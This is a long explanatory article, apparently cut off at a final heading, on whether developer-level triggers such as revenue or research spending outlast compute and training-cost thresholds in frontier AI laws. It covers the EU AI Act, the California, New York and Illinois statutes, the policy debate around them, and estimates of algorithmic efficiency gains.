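# Do developer-level triggers outlast compute and training-cost thresholds in frontier AI law?

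## What decides which AI developers a law covers

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. "Frontier" means the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. By late 2026, the European Union had such rules within its wider AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois had each passed a frontier AI law. Many companies and universities train AI models, and legislators did not mean to regulate them all. Each law therefore contains a trigger, a test that decides whether its duties apply to a given model or developer.

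In all four laws, coverage depends on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. The three American states add a test of the developer's annual revenue, and New York's legislators at one point used the cost of training. Others would base coverage on the firm itself because they believe that such a test will stay meaningful for longer as training methods improve and chips get cheaper. Judging that belief requires knowing what each kind of trigger measures and what it stands in for.

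### Why the trigger is a proxy

California's statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

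If a law covered every model that poses such a risk and no others, nobody could tell in time which models it covered. Developers find out what a model can do by training it and then examining it, and the examination is never complete. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the EU law's explanatory preamble, states that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after its release, or once other businesses start to build on it. But some of the precautions that regulators want, such as planning for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model from theft, are most useful if the developer takes them early.

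Legislators have therefore chosen a proxy, something measurable that tends to rise with the danger. The recital describes training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". This covers only the link between compute and capability, and the proxy also depends on more capable models being more dangerous. A trigger based on revenue needs a further link, because a firm with large sales may not spend the money on training advanced models.

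Compute is a convenient trigger because developers know beforehand how much they will use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, from the AI Act's preamble, says that training takes planning, including allocating computing resources at the start. A provider (the AI Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) must therefore notify the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Definitions in the California and New York laws likewise cover a person who has begun training a model and intends to use the required amount of computing power.

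When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the statute's definitions, it must also consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold makes it fairly easy for developers to tell in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the developer holds the best records of a training run. A firm already has its revenue for the preceding calendar year in its accounts, but revenue is a less direct sign of what its models can do.

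### How FLOP and training compute work

Legislators measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The thresholds count total operations, not operations per second. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the state threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days to perform 10^25 operations and nearly four months to perform 10^26.

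*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Union's Joint Research Centre, describes two main ways to estimate the total computation used to train a model. The hardware-based method uses the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long. The parameter-based method uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one. According to the collection, estimates are harder for models with complex architectures, and regulators would struggle to verify training runs, particularly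 undeclared ones.

The developer must also decide which operations to include. The state laws count the original training run plus later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data (training material that AI models produce), but the state definitions do not mention it. There is still dispute over which operations should count toward training compute.

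### Three kinds of trigger and two kinds of error

A compute threshold is a trigger set at a given amount of training compute. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, for example, which the model in the calculation above would exceed whether its developer were a large company or a start-up.

A training-cost threshold triggers a law when the money spent on training one model passes a set amount. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's law originally required a model to pass both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. A developer that spent $80 million on a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would not have met that test. Cost can also serve as evidence of compute. The copy of the AI Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists estimated training cost, time and energy use among the figures the Commission may consider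 in place of an operation count.

A developer-level trigger, which some writers call an entity-based trigger, depends on a property of the firm, such as its revenue or yearly research spending. California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue is an example. Whether a firm meets that threshold is the same for all its models, however it trained them.

A law can count spending on compute in either a training-cost threshold, which applies to a single model, or a developer-level test. The original New York text used a developer-level test. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A developer could reach that total across several models.

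Any of these triggers can be under-inclusive, missing developers the law is meant for, or over-inclusive, catching developers it is not meant for. A test of $500 million in revenue, for example, would miss an investor-funded laboratory that has $20 million in revenue and trains the most capable model in the world. The EU's compute threshold may have the opposite problem. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The AI Act intends the tier above this threshold for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If dozens of models pass the threshold while only a few are near the frontier, it is over-inclusive.

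Moving a numerical threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other. A higher threshold exempts developers behind the frontier, but it may also exempt one that has reached the frontier at lower cost. A trigger that works when the law is enacted will last only if both errors stay tolerable as the technology changes, without legislators having to keep revising the figure.

### What the laws provided in late 2026

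The table follows the statutory texts: the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026; AGORA's copy of the California statute; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The 10^26 figure comes from US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which attached reporting requirements to models of that size, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes.

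| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duties of the most heavily regulated group | Dates | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | None | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | AI Act Service Desk |
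| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | From 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | As in California, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

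The EU dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the California date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

The EU threshold is weaker than a fixed boundary. EU law imposes extra duties on models with high-impact capabilities, and a model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider may contest that presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that has not passed the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for designation in Recital 111 concern the model and its use, including the quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's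 autonomy and access to tools. They do not include the provider's revenue.

The American laws define two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are persons that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. The total includes revenue unrelated to AI, so a small frontier developer inside a large conglomerate counts as large.

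Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a new model, covering details such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state, ordinarily within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The enacted Illinois text places these duties on smaller frontier developers too, although McDermott describes the bill as applying to large ones.

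Developers above the revenue threshold, called large frontier developers, have additional, heavier obligations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, who outside the company checks their work, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. In New York, the threshold also affects enforcement, because the statute's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply to failures by large frontier developers.

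No law in the table uses firm size alone to decide which developers it covers. The revenue test applies only to developers who have already met the compute test, so the heaviest state duties fall only on developers who meet both. A retailer with $100 billion in sales whose only model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would have no duties under the three state laws. A start-up without revenue would have the lighter duties as soon as it deployed a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If developers became able to reach frontier capability with less than 10^26 operations, the revenue test as now written would not cover those whom the compute test missed. These four laws therefore provide no practical record of a purely developer-level trigger, and the claim that one would last longer needs other evidence.

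California's legislators explained in the statute's findings that they wanted a law that would follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

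## The argument that developer-level triggers last longer

No frontier AI law yet relies on the size or spending of the firm alone, so the claim that such a trigger would last longer rests on argument. The policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made this argument in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Others, including a group of experts whom California's governor had asked for advice, looked at the same problems with compute thresholds and reached a different conclusion.

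### What it means for a trigger to last

A trigger lasts if it passes tests of coverage, exclusion and administration while the text of the law stays the same.

A trigger fails on coverage if it misses developers it should include, as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would if a laboratory matched the world's best models with a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It fails on exclusion if it includes developers it should leave out, as the same threshold would if chips became so cheap that university groups far behind the frontier routinely exceeded it. It fails on administration if developers and officials cannot apply it without new technical definitions, as would happen if a new training method left nobody sure which operations to count.

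Whether a trigger lasts depends on whom legislators meant it to cover. Some want to cover the leading developers at any given date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A developer that stopped improving its models would soon drop out of that group. Other legislators may want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, a group that grows as more developers learn to build such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about the leading developers, and California's legislators also aimed to follow the frontier.

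The claim is also comparative. A developer-level trigger may need revision eventually and still outlast a compute threshold, provided the compute threshold fails sooner.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's premises

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, do not number their premises, but their argument needs three:

1. Compute thresholds drift, because a model's capability depends less and less on the compute that went into training it.
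2. The firms at the frontier, and the sums they spend, change more slowly than the models do.
3. The risks that frontier AI law addresses arise mainly in those firms.

Their main evidence for drift is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The bill's supporters wanted the threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which many people expected to come from much larger training runs. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason through a question before answering, and o1 did better the longer it reasoned. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

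Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a regulator could not fix the threshold just by changing the number, because training compute would have become a worse guide to capability. Part of this criticism depends on their definition of "training compute", which covers only the operations before reinforcement learning. The three state laws count reinforcement learning too, so their thresholds are less exposed to new training methods than the argument implies, though they still leave out the computation a model uses when it answers.

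The paper also concedes that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any threshold set in 2025. A compute threshold would therefore probably still cover those models, and the more serious worry is that it would fail to exclude other developers. Unless legislators keep raising the threshold, it will cover more and more developers behind the frontier, who will have compliance costs and take up the time of regulators with few technical staff.

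They list administrative questions that a compute definition must settle, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all later computation counts as training if a model keeps learning after its release. Two states with the same compute threshold could answer differently, so one state's law could cover a model that the other's does not. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports them, identifying only two earlier sets of open guidelines for such counting, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major technology companies. However, the shortage of guidelines affects cost accounting too, so a trigger based on spending does not fully avoid the problem.

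The paper bases its premise that firms change slowly on a comparison with other industries. A manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, so American regulators can deal with drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, and new products appear constantly, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development resembles banking. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and expect legislators to find it easier to track those firms and their budgets than to track training methods.

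The comparison explains why a regulator might want to watch the whole firm, but it gives little evidence of how quickly a dollar figure goes out of date. The paper gives no data on how fast the list of leading firms, or their budgets, had been changing. The premise also combines a claim about which firms lead with a claim about how much they spend, and the first can hold without the second. If the same five firms led for a decade while every AI company's research budget rose tenfold, a fixed spending threshold would by then also catch many firms behind them.

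Ball gave another reason in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Businesses already try to reduce their costs, including compute, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. They do not generally try to become smaller. This is a good argument for a trigger based on revenue, which firms want to increase. It is a weaker argument for one based on research spending, which is also a cost, although a firm competing for the lead may put whatever it saves into more research.

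The premise about risk rests on dangers that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method. A hostile employee might sabotage the firm's safety systems. A developer might own a highly autonomous model that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the most widely used systems to remain mostly under the control of frontier firms. They accept that a firm-based law might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but think it would still be necessary.

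### The sample trigger

The paper's sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It defines covered research and development as work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above typical human cognition.

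The sample trigger would cover a start-up with no revenue as soon as it planned to spend $1.2 billion this year on training and research, while a test of $500 million in revenue would not. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that spent $200 million adapting chatbots for its customers would meet the revenue test but not the sample trigger. The sample trigger would also exclude a laboratory that reached the frontier on $600 million a year, and in that case it would miss a developer it should cover.

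Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the wording as illustrative. Legislators could choose a different sum, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such trigger to change as the industry develops, though much less often than one based on models. They call the whole paper exploratory and allow that firm-based regulation may deserve "a somewhat more modest role" than they give it, but they are more confident that it should play a significant part.

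A spending trigger replaces the definition of training compute with a definition of research spending. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill that Ball wrote alone, shows how much detail this takes. It counts expenditures recognised under standard American accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, including data, staff and contractors but excluding general overheads. Someone would still have to decide how to treat a team that spent half its time on a frontier model and half on advertising software. Accountants routinely make such allocations, which is a reason to expect fewer disputes than over counting operations. But the bill's definition of frontier research refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", technical language that could also become outdated.

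The bill's threshold is $1 billion over the preceding 36 months, an average of about $333 million a year. The choice of period can matter as much as the sum, since a firm that spent $400 million in each of three years would meet this threshold but never the Carnegie version.

Firms might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing their research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to handle this. Courts can disregard the separate legal identity of a company set up for evasion, and banking regulators treat businesses under common control as one. Ball's bill likewise combines the spending of affiliates and treats a 25 percent voting interest as control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that an attempt to split research among subsidiaries would be obvious.

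### Triggers and duties are separate questions

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the duties in a frontier AI law should often concern the firm's conduct as a whole. Many proposals require a developer to publish information whenever it releases a new model, so someone has to decide how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and disclose major decisions between reports. This would remove the need to decide when a model counts as new.

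Legislators could accept this claim about what the law should require and still keep a compute threshold. The paper describes a law that would impose firm-wide duties on any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and suggests this could be a sensible intermediate step. California's statute already does something similar by requiring safety frameworks from large developers.

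Stolen training methods and hostile employees are good reasons to regulate what happens inside a firm, but they do not show that a spending test will keep identifying the right firms. To show that, one would need to know how much risk comes from developers who spend less than the threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of the criticisms of compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that more training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error at predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They propose using compute, which is easy to measure, only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve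 a closer look. Evaluations of those models would then determine which precautions the developer must take. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likewise treat a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

Heim and Koessler think compute suits this purpose because of six features:

- It tracks risk, if crudely.
- It is a single number that developers can calculate cheaply.
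- A developer that cuts compute to avoid the law, without better algorithms, will usually end up with a less capable model.
- Developers can estimate it before training starts.
- Outsiders such as cloud companies could check it without seeing how a model works.
- It rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares developers with few resources. In 2024 they put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on what they called an optimistic assumption about prices.

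A research budget has several of these features too. Firms plan it in advance and record it in their accounts, which outside auditors often check. Outside checks on compute are possible but still mostly unused. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States under its 2023 executive order, and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

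Compute has had a clear advantage in its connection to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this worked well for several years because developers improved models mainly by scaling up the first and largest stage of training, which took scarce chips and energy that regulators could track. Known statistical relationships also allowed rough forecasts of what a larger run would produce. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of compute written after the veto of SB 1047, argues that alternatives such as the number of users or the money spent on a model are even less closely related to performance. The number of users also becomes known only after release, which is too late for a law that aims to find dangerous capabilities before they do harm.

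None of these writers defends a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compute threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which recommends compute-based requirements for the United Kingdom, also expects them to be adjusted and supplemented with other measures. The defenders of compute thresholds therefore mostly do not claim that their trigger would last longest without amendment. They think a trigger that needs updating is worth having if it selects the right models now.

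In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo (2025) are the most explicit in preferring compute, combined with other tests, to developer-level thresholds "at present". The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published their comments in April 2025 as the authors' own views. They argue that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and that compute best meets these criteria. They admit that compute adapts less naturally to change than a test of capability or risk would. They also argue that any threshold will become obsolete, and may become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, so a law needs regular updating whatever it measures.

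### The California Report

Arnold and Bernardo were commenting on a draft from the working group that Newsom had convened in September 2024. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025, three weeks before the Carnegie paper. It sorts thresholds into four groups, by whether they measure the developer, the cost of a model (including training compute), the model's performance, or its impact on the public. It advises legislators to start from the purpose of the law. Revenue or number of employees may suit a rule meant to spare small businesses, while test results may suit one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities.

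For frontier AI, they find generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". Their chief example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. They say it shows that a small entity can develop a highly influential and potentially risky model, which a test of firm size might miss. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as number of employees. The same tests could also catch very large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because a firm's total size includes its business outside AI.

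The group also advised against using training compute alone, partly because better algorithms may require very frequent changes to the threshold. It wanted legislators to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. Despite the group's objections to generic developer-level tests, California adopted one in September 2025, a revenue threshold, alongside the compute test. The combination answers the objection about large companies in other industries, but not the one about small firms with powerful models.

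### Revenue thresholds to protect start-ups

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, also favour a developer-level trigger, but for a different reason. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with an interest in the success of start-ups, they want to spare small AI companies the cost of compliance. They would use revenue to decide who can bear the burden of regulation, because a company with substantial revenue can hire lawyers and auditors. They do not claim that revenue shows who builds dangerous models.

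Appenzeller and Perault of a16z share the doubts about fixed technical figures. They note that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters, and that two years later most commercial models were larger than that. But they would probably object to Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger as well. They estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts, so a firm whose final run cost $100 million could have spent $1 billion in all. They see such spending as necessary to compete with larger companies and do not want legislators to treat it as a sign that a firm is large. Ball and Ramakrishnan would think a law had failed if it exempted an investor-funded laboratory at the frontier, whereas a16z may think the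 exemption is meant for such a company.

According to the National Law Review, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the $500 million figure in New York's revenue test to align the state's law with California's.

### Which premise each objection attacks

Defenders of compute thresholds mainly dispute that capability depends less and less on training compute. Heim and Koessler expected techniques applied after the main training run to improve models, but not enough to match several generations of growth in compute. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They wrote before reasoning models like o1 had spread through the industry. Arnold and Bernardo, writing afterwards, reply that when models use the same amount of computation to answer, those with more training compute still tend to perform better. That would make training compute a fair guide to which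 of two models is stronger, though a fixed figure such as 10^26 could still go out of date.

DeepSeek's rise counts against the premise that the leading firms change slowly, because it shows how quickly a newcomer can join them. To the extent that its models are risky, it also counts against the premise that the risks arise mainly in the largest firms. Arnold and Bernardo also challenge this second premise, attributing the special difficulties of advanced models to "the models themselves, not their creators", who vary considerably.

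The California group's complaints about employee numbers and about established companies in other industries concern the choice of measure, so they do not undermine any of the three premises. The sample trigger avoids both problems because a laboratory with few employees can spend more than $1 billion on AI research, while a retailer trying out chatbots will not. Whether the trigger would have covered DeepSeek depends on how much DeepSeek spent.

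Ball and Ramakrishnan assume, without saying so, that the firms that spend the most also have the most capable models, and Transformer's objection is to this assumption. If spending on a single model is a poor guide to its performance, a firm's whole research budget may be a worse one, because it also covers projects that never become part of any model. Appenzeller and Perault accept that compute thresholds drift. Their argument doesn't need the other two premises, because a revenue threshold can protect start-ups wherever the risks arise.

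## Algorithmic efficiency and falling chip prices

Ball and Ramakrishnan's premise that compute thresholds drift has support beyond reasoning models such as o1. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and a dollar buys more computation as chips improve. Both trends make AI development cheaper, but they affect a threshold differently.

### What each trend does to a threshold

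Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind model design that performed about as well as the standard design with less than a sixth as many training tokens. Under the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a developer who made the same saving on a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 5 × 10^25. The model would be just as capable but would fall below the American threshold of 10^26.

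Cheaper chips allow more developers to afford training runs above a compute threshold, but they do not change which runs exceed it. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP uses the same number of operations on an old chip as on a new one. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer with $35 million could buy 5 × 10^25. If prices halved, the same $35 million would buy 10^26.

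Heim and Koessler relied on the high cost of large training runs to exempt developers with few resources. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops held by two Washington research centres, expected the same effect. This exemption becomes less reliable as the price of computation falls.

The cost of a training run is the number of operations multiplied by the price per operation. Better algorithms reduce the number and cheaper chips reduce the price, so either can bring a capable model below a training-cost threshold. The table also lists growing training budgets as a pressure, because developers have historically spent more on each generation of models even as computation became cheaper.

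| Pressure | Compute threshold | Training-cost threshold | Threshold on a firm's yearly research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | A capable model can fall below it | A capable model can fall below it | No change if firms reinvest the saving; a capable firm can fall below it if they do not |
| Cheaper chips | Operation counts stay the same, but more developers can afford to exceed it | A capable model can fall below it | As for better algorithms |
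| Larger training budgets | More models exceed it | More models exceed it | More firms exceed it |

### Estimates of efficiency gains

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that showed how well language models predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then fitted a formula in which a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as the developer adds parameters (N) or training data (D):

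loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, then estimated how quickly their value had grown. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, developers need about a third as much compute as a year earlier for the same performance, which people usually describe as a gain of 3x a year.

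That figure is now mainly of historical interest. The data end in 2023, and the estimate covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, not the later stages that produced reasoning models. The formula also wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that one of the paper's co-authors wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models.

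Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round the shortage of long-running tests. Developers usually outgrow a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) within a year or two, so old and new models rarely take the same one. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single capability scale. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

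C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, and the average k was 0.168. The efficiency gain is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

The weak point is k, which the researchers could estimate only from model families in which the developer had used the same methods at several sizes. They had enough data for just three such families, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The original Llama family implied a gain of 5x a year, Llama 2 4x, and Llama 3.1 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

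The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) for models released between 2023 and 2025. Its method is simpler. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, the author took the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median estimate was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported lines was about 60x.

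Some of these lines pass through only two or three models, and the individual results range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. In the LessWrong comments on the full version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic objected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44x but left the median at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Later developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use some of their compute when they answer, which the training figures do not count. Even so, the critic agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress. The critic's forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13x in the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models.

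After weighing the other literature, the author estimated 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. The co-author writing in Epoch AI's newsletter settled on 10x, with an interval from 2x to 50x. Estimates from company insiders and price data are somewhat lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a study that found about 3x after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. It seems safe to say that efficiency improves several times over each year. The evidence does not support a more exact figure, let alone writing one into law as an automatic adjustment.

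### Steady progress or occasional jumps

The improvements behind these smooth yearly estimates may arrive unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing older and newer ways of building language models at different amounts of compute. At the scale of 2023's training runs, 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from one change, replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

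The gain from the transformer also grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports a gain of about 6x at 10^15 operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a combined gain of over 20,000x, but the largest experiments stopped at 10^18, so the trend may not hold that far. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for a developer who never went beyond 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight.

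If this is right, a small developer benefits less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest. A regulator with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 still has reason to worry, because the gains are largest at those scales. Uneven progress also makes it hard to revise a threshold on a fixed schedule, because a figure could stay suitable for several years and then become obsolete within months of one new design.

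Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Epoch AI's newsletter cites distillation, which a later section covers, and the shift from unfiltered web pages to selected and often AI-generated training text. A threshold that counts operations does not measure any of this work, although the developer may have spent heavily on it.

### Why catching up is faster than advancing

The MIRI figures are high partly because they measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after the first model has reached it. Most people have in mind progress at the frontier, which is how much further the best developers can go with a given amount of compute.

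A follower has several advantages over the first developer. It knows that the capability is possible. Researchers publish methods or take them to new employers, so the follower can skip experiments that failed elsewhere. It can also use the leader's model to produce training data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways laboratories with little compute can improve their efficiency: inventing better methods than their richer rivals, copying the rivals' methods, and learning from the rivals' models. Only the first could take them past the frontier, since the other two mainly help them catch up.

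The first developer to reach a capability may also have used more compute than it needed. In an example from MIRI, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a certain score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that score about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap did not come from a tenfold improvement invented that week. A measure of catch-up still includes it because the capability had become available with far less compute, and a regulator may care about it for the same reason.

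Comparing two models from the same company is more informative. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. According to MIRI, the newer model did better on benchmarks and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. Part of its advantage came from reasoning at length before answering, which takes more compute each time the model is used.

The rate of catch-up shows how long a fixed number of operations, or a fixed sum of money, continues to correspond to a particular capability. A fast rate does not mean that a small developer will soon match the best model, because by the time a follower has reproduced last year's capability with a tenth of the compute, the leaders usually have more capable models. Whether leaders gain more than followers from the same discoveries is a separate question.

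### How quickly a fixed figure goes out of date

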